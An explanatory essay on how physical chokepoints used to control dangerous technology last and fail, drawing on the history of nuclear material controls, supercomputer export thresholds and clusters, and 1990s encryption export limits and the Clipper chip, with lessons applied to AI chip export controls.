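# Controlling hardware after software has spread: how long physical chokepoints last, and what that means for AI chips

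## What a physical chokepoint is and how it fails

A physical chokepoint is a material, part or machine that a capability requires and that few suppliers make, so a government can withhold it. Governments turn to chokepoints when the knowledge behind a dangerous capability is already public. People can share the design of a pistol, the recipe for a synthetic drug or the trained parameters of an AI model as files, and nobody can recall a file once strangers have copies. But using the file may still require ammunition, a particular chemical or a building full of specialised chips. Since the 1940s, governments have tried some version of this approach with nuclear material, supercomputers, encryption products, satellite navigation receivers, drug ingredients, gun parts, drone components and, most recently, AI chips.

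Most of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or criminal ones, so a complete ban would do a lot of damage. Governments usually rely on export controls, which are rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Inside a country, they use purchase permits and sales records for a similar purpose.

Sastry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why hardware is easier to control than software. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy and reshare it almost for free, even after the original website takes it down. A chip has a finite throughput, so while one user occupies it another cannot, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out, for example by unplugging it. Economists call goods with these two properties rival and excludable, and a published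 file has neither property.

### What makes an item controllable

Withholding hardware makes sense only if some dangerous use requires it, the adversary is able to carry out that use, and the hardware has features that let someone keep track of it. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a Stanford study from the late 1990s, states these premises for supercomputers, but they apply equally to a chemical or a gun barrel.

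A small number of suppliers is the feature people tend to notice first. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A single supplier with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 4 × 25² = 2,500. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market for the machines that print the most advanced chips scores 10,000, while the use of frontier AI models, spread over a dozen providers, scores about 1,150.

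A high score means little if buyers can switch to something else. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman describe a "chokepoint effect", in which a state with jurisdiction over a network's central points denies its adversaries access. An interview on the concept, published by the Japan Economic Foundation, contrasts coal with dollar clearing. If Australia stopped selling coal to China, Chinese firms would pay more and buy it elsewhere, but a global bank that lost access to the dollar clearing system would have nowhere else to go. Similarly, in the sanctions model in *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), the damage depends on how easily buyers can find new sellers and how well production can continue without one input.

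The price of a scarce input is a poor guide to its importance as a chokepoint. The input is often a tiny share of the finished product's cost, so even a steep price rise barely changes the total. Akimitsu points out that the threat is losing the input altogether.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a chokepoint's power depends on how much stock buyers hold, how long they need to approve a new supplier, and how long new capacity takes to build. A restriction hurts buyers at once because none of these can change quickly. Over time it also gives them a reason to stockpile, redesign and fund domestic research, so using a chokepoint tends to make it fail sooner.

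*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government of whether it could still control supercomputer exports, gives the most practical checklist of what makes hardware easy or hard to control. Large machines that need liquid cooling and their own room are hard to move secretly. Tracking gets harder as the number in use grows, from easy with a dozen machines to impossible with tens of thousands, and manufacturers' estimates of where it fails range from about 200 to several thousand. Sales through dealers hide the final customer. A low entry price widens the market, since many university and corporate departments could buy a computer from their own budgets if it cost less than roughly half a million dollars. Old machines end up in second-hand markets, and owners can turn some small machines into large ones by adding processors.

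Servicing after sale is an easily overlooked way to monitor hardware. The technicians who maintained big computers were also the manufacturer's "eyes and ears", but they have no reason to return to a machine that runs for years without needing service. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) describe mass-produced processors as the opposite extreme from big computers. Hundreds fit in a suitcase, and owners replace them when they break.

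Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart say that controllability is a matter of degree. A government can control almost any item if it spends enough on policing it, and how much is worth spending depends on how bad the feared misuse would be.

### Five ways a control fails

Leakage is the movement of controlled goods to forbidden users through smuggling, resale, front companies or rental. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) describe a Cold War case in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, breaking the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls from 1949 to 1994. American analysts began to uncover the sale in 1987, when they noticed unusually sophisticated propellers on Soviet submarines. Lind and Mastanduno argue that leakage gets worse as controls age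 because lists of controlled goods keep growing. A longer list is harder to police and costs allied firms more sales, which makes their governments less keen to enforce it. A Hoover Institution study of controls on the Soviet Union and China similarly finds that highly specialised lists can delay access to particular technologies, while the value of broad ones is doubtful.

Substitution means replacing the controlled item with one that is not controlled. In the early 1990s, IBM advertised that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory.

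Sometimes the replacement is a rival product from a country that does not apply the control, a situation known as foreign availability. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the item must come from a non-US source, be obtainable in fact, be of comparable quality, and exist in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. A few samples on a foreign market do not count. The American definition also includes goods that the target country makes for itself. If the item passes this test, the government normally lifts the control. The president can keep it on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end the foreign availability.

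Domestic production means that the target of a control makes the controlled item itself. Indian institutes, unhappy with the price and conditions of foreign supercomputers, introduced their own in 1992, though they built it around commercially available processors rather than making the chips themselves. Real cases are often mixed like this. The time domestic production takes varies enormously. The most advanced chip-printing machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Gallium, a metal used in electronics, looks almost as concentrated on Akimitsu's index, at close to 9,800, yet it is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. One country dominates because it built the processing plants, and other countries could build them too.

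A chokepoint can also fail because the requirement falls. The capability comes to need less of the controlled item, until uncontrolled goods are enough, and nobody has to break a rule or copy a machine. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart conjectured in 1995 that most of the national security work done on American supercomputers could already run on machines that nobody could control, or would be able to by the end of the decade.

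Their method shows when this kills a control. Suppose a rule covers every computer above some performance threshold T. Let L be the performance of the best machine that is impossible to control in practice. Let U be the performance needed by the least demanding dangerous application that still requires more than L. The threshold has to sit between the two:

L ≤ T ≤ U

If T is below L, the rule burdens honest sellers and stops hardly anyone. If T is above U, it leaves machines that the application needs uncontrolled. L rises as mass-market hardware improves, and applications can come to need less powerful hardware as methods get more efficient. Once every dangerous application lies below L, there is no U and no sensible place to put the threshold.

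Even then, the control may be useful, because the best available capability may also be advancing. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes an "access effect", which lets more people train a model of a given quality, from a "performance effect", which lets each developer get more out of the same investment. A control could therefore stop restricting last year's capability but still restrict this year's best. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), however, expects models trained with modest resources to approach the leaders, because each extra dollar of computing buys a smaller improvement.

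Finally, a chokepoint can fail when the owner of a device removes a lock built into it. A lock here is a limit set by the maker, such as a speed cut-off or a location check, and it is attractive because it still works after the sale. But a drone pilot, for example, can load altered software that ignores the maker's no-fly zones. Sastry and colleagues think hardware locks would probably resist tampering better than software locks, which users can easily modify. In 2024, however, they also called the hardware locks proposed for AI chips speculative and unproven.

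### Measuring how long a control lasts

People who argue about whether a control has failed often use undefined terms. When the US government loosened its computer controls in July 1999, it said the machines had become "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, could not assess the decision in its later *Export Controls* report because neither term had a clear definition or appeared in law or regulation. GAO had already complained in *Export Controls* (1998) that *Building on the Basics*, which the government relied on for an earlier loosening in 1996, lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. That criticism is partly fair. The checklist of features in *Building on the Basics* makes sense, but the estimates of how many machines are too many to track came from manufacturers, who had an interest in looser rules.

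Dates are harder to argue with, and the same five entries work for a chemical, a radio receiver or a chip:

- the year the control began
- the first bypass, meaning the first known success against it
- the routine bypass, meaning the point at which bypassing it became cheap and common
- the year the government withdrew the rule, if it did
- who is still denied the item or the capability

The time between the first bypass and routine bypass often matters more than either date alone. One success may require a rare skill or an intelligence service. Bypass is routine when an ordinary member of the group the rule is meant to stop can repeat it at little extra cost. The quantity needed also matters. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, so a single theft could be a disaster, but a single smuggled chip is nearly worthless to someone who needs thousands to train a large AI model.

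Withdrawal of a control should be listed separately because it is weak evidence that the control failed. Governments drop some rules because exporters lobby against them, and they keep others long after the rules have stopped working. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart complained that officials put off reviewing the computer thresholds until industry pressure built up, which left outdated limits in force.

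A control's lifespan is hard to measure. Successful smugglers don't disclose what they did, so the first known bypass may come years after the first actual one. If a control still works, we know only its minimum lifespan. One that began in 2022 and that nobody routinely evades in 2026 has lasted at least four years.

### Aims and targets

Whether a bypassed control has failed depends on what it was for. A government may want to prevent a target from ever getting a capability, to delay the target, or to make the capability harder to get. Prevention is the most demanding goal, since it can fail if the target succeeds even once. Delay helps only if the government uses the extra years well. Making the capability harder to get can work even when everyone knows how to bypass the control, as long as doing so is expensive, slow or likely to end in arrest. An expert interviewed by The Cipher Brief,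 a national security publication, describes the goal for AI chips as making evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale".

Much of the disagreement about CoCom comes from confusing these aims. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Lind and Mastanduno say that it clearly failed if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union becoming a military equal, but plausibly helped if the aim was to keep a Western lead. They cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain directed the Defense Department's export control effort, so he was not a neutral source. The Soviet economy was also bad at absorbing the technology it obtained, so some of the lead would probably have existed without controls.

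Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that American controls on chips and hardware will not, on their own, prevent China from developing advanced AI. Even if that is right, the controls might still slow China down. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, accepts that export controls make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but argues that the effect is too small to give the United States an advantage or to make up for the damage the controls do. This is the more serious objection to controls that only raise costs, because the country imposing them also loses sales and annoys its allies.

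Who the target is matters just as much. A state can spend ten years and billions of dollars building its own supply, use spies to steal designs, and buy through companies in third countries. Criminal groups have money and smuggling routes but can rarely build an advanced industry, so they look for leaks and substitutes. An individual usually has neither the money nor the patience, and may be put off by a permit requirement or a high price.

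Individuals can be harder to stop than states. A lone person often needs only one working item, which they may be able to buy as a consumer product or make from instructions on the internet, while a state may need thousands of units that all work reliably. So the same control can work against one and fail against the other.

### Why famous cases mislead

The best-known attempts at this kind of control are often well known because they failed. Published workarounds and smuggling scandals make news more than buyers who gave up. Familiar cases therefore probably include too many failures to be a good guide to how often controls fail in general.

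Some controls have succeeded more quietly. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged that Cold War controls on powerful computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few examples of an adversary secretly acquiring a Western machine and putting it to use. CEPA, which is sceptical of most export controls, makes an exception for military jet engine components, where the restrictions covered the know-how for making the parts as much as the parts themselves. Both examples are open to dispute, because an undetected theft would not appear in the record. A biased set of cases can still show why some controls held for decades while others collapsed within a few years, but the details of each item and target matter more for this than the overall count of successes and failures.

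## Nuclear material and supercomputers: two Cold War controls

Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments have restricted both since the 1940s. No other physical chokepoint of this kind has held for so long. The United States also tried to keep the physics secret, but using the bomb had already revealed the most useful fact. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, testifying in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the thing went off. Controls on supercomputers, which Washington imposed partly to slow other countries' nuclear programmes, had a very different history because the machines got cheaper every year.

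### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960. American analysts then began to write about an "Nth country problem", since nobody knew how many more would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, started an experiment to test whether a country could design a bomb without access to secrets.

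The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has published the surviving paperwork. The laboratory picked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion, so that owning a few would change a small country's foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified technical help, including computer time. They had to avoid classified information, and they communicated with their supervisors only in writing so that a supervisor's expression could not give anything away. The laboratory still gave them security clearances, because under American law a new weapon design is classified from the moment it is created, even if its inventor used only public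 sources.

They chose a plutonium weapon, the harder of the two types the United States had used in 1945. They thought it gave a country more room for later development and found it the more interesting problem. The laboratory's reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden finished their draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the experiment ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

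It is less clear that the design would have worked. The usual evidence is Dobson's recollection that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, told him the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, objects in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the phrase is vague and that Dobson recalled it decades later. The Energy Department blacked out the report's conclusions. In the few surviving lines of the technical review, Livermore's calculations disagree with two of the designers' numbers, and the reviewers describe confidence in the predicted explosion as unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that we have no evidence the design was a success.

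The newer records weaken that conclusion a little. Frank told officials in the late 1960s that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department official wrote in a notice that the design was workable. But Frank worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and the official was repeating what he had heard at a briefing.

A government with a few good physicists could therefore probably have got a crude design out of public sources, without being sure how well it would work. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. He also thought stolen blueprints would convey only basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to pass on. So design knowledge remained a barrier for a state, though a low one.

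### Why the material is still hard to get

Most of the difficulty lay in making the plutonium, according to the experiment's own cost estimates. The design took three person-years, but the plutonium plant would have cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in 1960s dollars, with a staff of several hundred.

Neither material occurs in nature in a form usable in a weapon, so a country has to produce it in large industrial plants. The plants need specialised equipment that few firms make, and intelligence agencies can watch for their construction. Since the 1970s the main exporting countries have coordinated their licensing through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They set it up after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

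Weapons-grade material also has no consumer market, so no manufacturer has had a reason to make it cheaper for millions of customers. Most civilian power stations run on much less enriched uranium. In 2003, Burr called access to weapons-grade material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive repeated that judgement in 2025.

The worst leak involved gas centrifuges, the machines that most producers now use to enrich uranium. Centrifuge plants are smaller, use less electricity and are easier to hide than earlier enrichment plants, so the physical requirement had already fallen somewhat. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home. Pakistan bought many parts from European firms, often as separate items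 that export lists did not yet cover. Khan later used the same network to sell designs, parts and machines to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

Khan's network badly weakened the control on centrifuges, because a state could buy the results of his theft instead of placing its own spy inside an enrichment company. Iran and North Korea still needed years of effort and large programmes of their own to build working enrichment plants. Libya bought components in bulk and received a bomb design, but it had made no weapons material by the time it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003.

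Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed it. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. Nine is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the control on nuclear material is only part of the reason. Japan and Germany, for example, could have built their own weapons but chose to rely on treaties and an alliance with the United States.

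The case for the control is stronger for groups with no industry. No terrorist organisation is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb. Selden said in 2003 that a technically savvy group with a lot of resources could certainly develop a weapon. If he is right, keeping the material away from such groups is very important.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, known as safeguards. After missing a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, the IAEA wrote an additional protocol, which countries have been able to sign since 1997. It gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites.

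Safeguards can expose a diversion of nuclear material, but they cannot stop a government that no longer minds being caught. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the agency could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

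The United States put fissile material under government control by law in 1946. The first bypass came only three years later, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb made with its own plutonium. Yet eighty years after the law, bypassing the control is still expensive and rare.

### Supercomputer thresholds

When the United States and Japan tightened their joint rules on supercomputers in 1991, the White House said the machines were particularly important for developing nuclear weapons and missiles. Restricting them could not have prevented a country from building its first bomb, since American physicists designed theirs with slide rules. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that fast computers are more useful to countries that have already tested, which can feed their test data into simulations and then build smaller warheads or carry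 out fewer tests. A country without the data gets much less out of the same machine. Supercomputers also help with code-breaking, submarine detection and aircraft design.

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly every computer that went to a communist country. That became impossible once manufacturers were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling early models such as the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers were controlled separately. The United States and Japan, the only major makers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest models, which they identified by name.

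In 1991 they replaced the names with a number. A computer now counted as a supercomputer if it could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second, or 195 MTOPS. The figure was theoretical because officials calculated it from the hardware instead of running a program to measure it. The calculation depended mainly on how fast each arithmetic unit could work and the length of the numbers it handled.

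The table shows how the level above which a computer needed a licence changed over time. From 1996 the figures are for the group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
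| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By the end, officials based it on what computer companies were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and they set the threshold at 28,000. The 190,000 threshold matched a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

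### The gap between what buyers can get and what armies need

Goodman and colleagues had tried in 1995 to give the threshold a firmer basis by estimating its lower limit, L, and its upper limit, U. L was the performance of the best uncontrollable machine, which they took to be the faster of the fastest Western machine too common to track and the fastest machine available in the target countries. U was the performance needed for the least demanding military use above L. To find U, they asked people who did military computing for the smallest machine that would be of practical use to them. The answer often depended on how soon they needed a result, since a computer that takes a month to find a missile is useless.

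For the middle of 1995 they put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of applications, in weapons research and development, started at roughly 7,000. Another started at about 10,000 and included battlefield surveillance, weather forecasts for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles. Taking the upper estimate of L, the threshold had to satisfy:

5,000 ≤ T ≤ 7,000

The licensing threshold was 1,500 when 6,000 would have worked, so exporters were applying for licences to sell computers that buyers could easily get anyway.

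The authors expected L to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. At that point the research applications would be out of reach of any control, and the threshold could only protect those at 10,000:

7,500 ≤ T ≤ 10,000

They expected L to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Both groups would then run on uncontrollable machines, and a threshold would make sense only if a more demanding application had appeared. At the forecast rate of growth, a threshold of 6,000 would have been out of date within about a year. They recommended a review at least every twelve months.

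U is the less reliable of the two limits. It depends on what practitioners said they needed, and the whole study had to be done in about three months. The designers of the F-22, America's most advanced fighter at the time, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, far below even the 1995 estimate of L.

The government took only part of the advice. In January 1996 it set the civilian threshold at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the range, but its military threshold of 2,000 was less than half of L and so, by the study's reasoning, unenforceable from the first day. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that handled the licences, later confirmed that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997, as the study had predicted.

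Weapons laboratories did get hold of such machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor reportedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the machine went back to the United States that November. In both cases American officials found out and got some remedy, which they could do because the machines and their makers were still identifiable.

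Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998 with a new co-author, Patrick Homer. They concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. There were plenty of military applications, but it was difficult to find ones that were extremely important, that a worrying country was likely to pursue, and that would suffer badly without a computer the United States could withhold.

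### Clusters of ordinary computers

The 1995 study acknowledged that it had given little attention to clusters. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers connected by a fast network. A programmer divides a large calculation into pieces, each computer works on one piece, and the computers exchange results as they go. No single machine has to be fast enough to need a licence, so a buyer can acquire the whole cluster legally, in small lots.

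A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit for unlicensed exports to civilian buyers in China was about to rise to 12,300 MTOPS. Even after it rose to 28,000 in August 2000, a cluster could be two and a half times as powerful as the limit allowed. The fastest mass-market processor at the time had a performance of between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty of them would add up to 70,000, ignoring the losses from connecting them.

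GAO found clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and at a research centre in Bangalore. Another Indian facility was advertising its cluster design despite being on the American list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes. If the control began with the 1984 agreement, bypassing it became routine after about fifteen years.

Officials at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. Some problems are also hard to split among processors, because each piece constantly needs results from the others and the processors spend much of their time waiting. Developers who spread AI training over many sites face a similar problem. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster was therefore less useful than a supercomputer with the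 same rating, and the control may still have caused its targets some delay and extra work.

In December 2000 GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective, because it covered individual machines and could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled ones together. It also called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly data reached the processor from memory or from other machines. A group of officials, academics and industry representatives had found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

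GAO also criticized the president's reasons for raising the threshold. The law required an assessment of every important military use at the new level, but the August 2000 report to Congress covered 22 of the 172 applications that the 1998 study had identified. The omission was a little less serious than that comparison suggests, because the 1998 study had warned that running a program on a machine of a certain speed does not prove that the program needs one that fast.

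The Commerce and Defense departments broadly agreed with GAO about clusters and MTOPS. They rejected its proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no documents showing that they were.

Nobody had found out what foreign militaries were doing with their computers. Goodman and his co-authors had asked the US government which countries could use computers productively, and for which purposes, and had received few answers. There is strong evidence that by 2000 the threshold no longer limited how much computing power a country could assemble, but very little on whether any weapons programme benefited.

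The controls stayed in force after the case for them had gone. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending them, but a law Congress had passed in the late 1990s required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1998 rules would have required a licence to export many of them to a civilian buyer in China.

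Officials and outside experts looked for something better to control, and one idea was to restrict the switches and interface cards that join computers into clusters. Critics replied that other countries sold these parts cheaply. Industry representatives told GAO that only some high-end networking products could be controlled, because these used proprietary technology and needed the maker's support to work well.

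Governments eventually changed the unit they used to measure computer speed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that replaced CoCom in 1996, adopted adjusted peak performance in December 2005, and the United States followed in 2006. It counts additions and multiplications of long numbers in weighted teraflops, or trillions per second. Supporters of a teraflop threshold argued that governments could keep track of the few machines that were that fast. Critics thought it only replaced one measure of speed with another that would also go out of date. The United States later returned to performance thresholds for AI chips.

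## Encryption export controls and the Clipper chip, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s its users were mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the United States put it on the Munitions List, the State Department's register of goods that count as arms. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the same laws covered rocket launchers. The National Security Agency (NSA) advised on export licences. It intercepts foreign communications, so it had a direct interest in keeping good encryption out of foreign hands.

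Because encryption was classed as a munition, each product needed its own export approval. The rules were much stricter than those for dual-use goods, where officials consider whether buyers could get a similar product from another country. The munitions rules became hard to defend once banks and companies began sending data between computers. Diffie and Landau point out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar transfer looks exactly like one good enough to protect a top-secret message.

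### How strong encryption became public

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public-key cryptography. Previously, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could write to each other securely. In the new method, each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can read it. Three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working version, RSA, in 1977. The same year, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a conventional cipher with a 56-bit key that IBM had designed, and banks came to rely on it.

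The NSA tried to slow the research down. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, describes an NSA employee's warning that a talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The group consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The NSA also put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then lifted it. According to Diffie and Landau, the government wanted the same automatic secrecy that covered nuclear weapon designs. It got only a voluntary scheme in which researchers could show the NSA their papers before publication.

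Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 as a free program that let people encrypt their email and files with public-key methods. He hurried, partly because a Senate bill that January said communications companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages. Zimmermann could legally give the program to other Americans, but exporting it without a licence was a crime. He said he would share it only within the United States. Copies soon spread around the world, and the Customs Service opened an investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason.

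PGP was an early and very public way around the export controls, but at first it made little difference to most people's privacy. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the policy fights of the 1990s, and several remembered PGP as far too difficult for an ordinary person. The NSA worried more about large companies building encryption into products that millions of people already used. Stewart Baker, the agency's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

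### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed that products could get faster export approval if they used an approved cipher with a key of no more than 40 bits. Officials usually refused licences for longer keys, with exceptions for uses such as banking.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the cipher is well designed, an attacker can do little better than try the keys one by one, and each added bit doubles the work:

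2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion keys

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed 65,536 months, or roughly 5,500 years, to find a 56-bit key. This made key length attractive to regulate, but limits were very difficult to maintain because the person sending a message would hardly notice the difference between a 40-bit and a 56-bit key.

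Even 40-bit encryption would have been a nuisance to the NSA if enough people had used it, because an agency scanning huge numbers of messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to keep each one. The reason for setting the limit at 40 bits is unclear, but *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) cites the view that it was probably a political compromise.

No law stopped Americans from using stronger encryption at home, but the export limit affected them anyway. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and maintaining two versions of a product was expensive. Selling two versions also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Netscape made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. Many other companies sold the weak version everywhere or, as with Windows 95, left encryption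 out.

Froomkin therefore concludes that the policy failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States but delayed a standard product that ordinary people could use. The delay was possible because a few American companies supplied much of the world's software. This commercial chokepoint depended on those companies keeping their customers.

### The Clipper chip

Governments had no physical chokepoint left to control. Any ordinary computer could run PGP, and they could hardly restrict ordinary computers just to stop people from encrypting their email. To limit encryption through hardware, they first had to persuade people to buy special hardware.

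In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to use the alternative and recalled the original models. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new ones. The White House announced the chip inside them, called Clipper, in April 1993.

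Clipper used a secret NSA cipher, Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. That gave it about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES, and companies could export it. The catch was key escrow, an arrangement in which someone else holds a copy of the key. It worked like this:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent key. Two government agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct that key.
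2. When two Clipper phones connected, their chips agreed on a temporary key for the call.
3. Each chip sent a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the serial number (32 bits), the temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits) and a check value (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole block with another key that all Clipper chips shared.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call until it had a block that passed the check.
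5. Investigators with a wiretap order could record the call, open the block and read the serial number. They then asked the two agencies for their halves of the permanent key, which let them recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

The Clipper chip was an early built-in hardware control, broadly similar to those since proposed for AI chips. Its makers designed it to resist physical tampering.

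Congress had not given the government power to make Clipper compulsory. Froomkin describes a plan to use the government's buying power instead. If federal agencies bought enough Clipper phones, the price would fall, and anyone who wanted to talk securely to an agency would need one too. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 public comments on the proposed standard were favourable. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994.

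Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw the same year. The NSA had lent him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he learned. He wanted to know how the system made users send a genuine access block. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's permanent key, so it couldn't check whether the block contained the temporary key. It relied on the 16-bit check value, which had only 65,536 possibilities. By trial and error, a user could produce a block that passed the check but was useless to investigators, and so use the strong cipher without giving the government access.

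*The New York Times* put the story on its front page. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes Baker's complaint that the press distorted it, since Blaze had not questioned the security that the chip gave its users. Baker was right about that, but government access was the reason for Clipper.

The discovery probably mattered less than Kehl and colleagues suggest when they call it Clipper's "final death blow". The government kept pursuing key escrow for another three years, and none of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought Blaze's paper had been decisive. Blaze himself thinks it may have sped up Clipper's failure, but that Clipper would have failed even with a better check.

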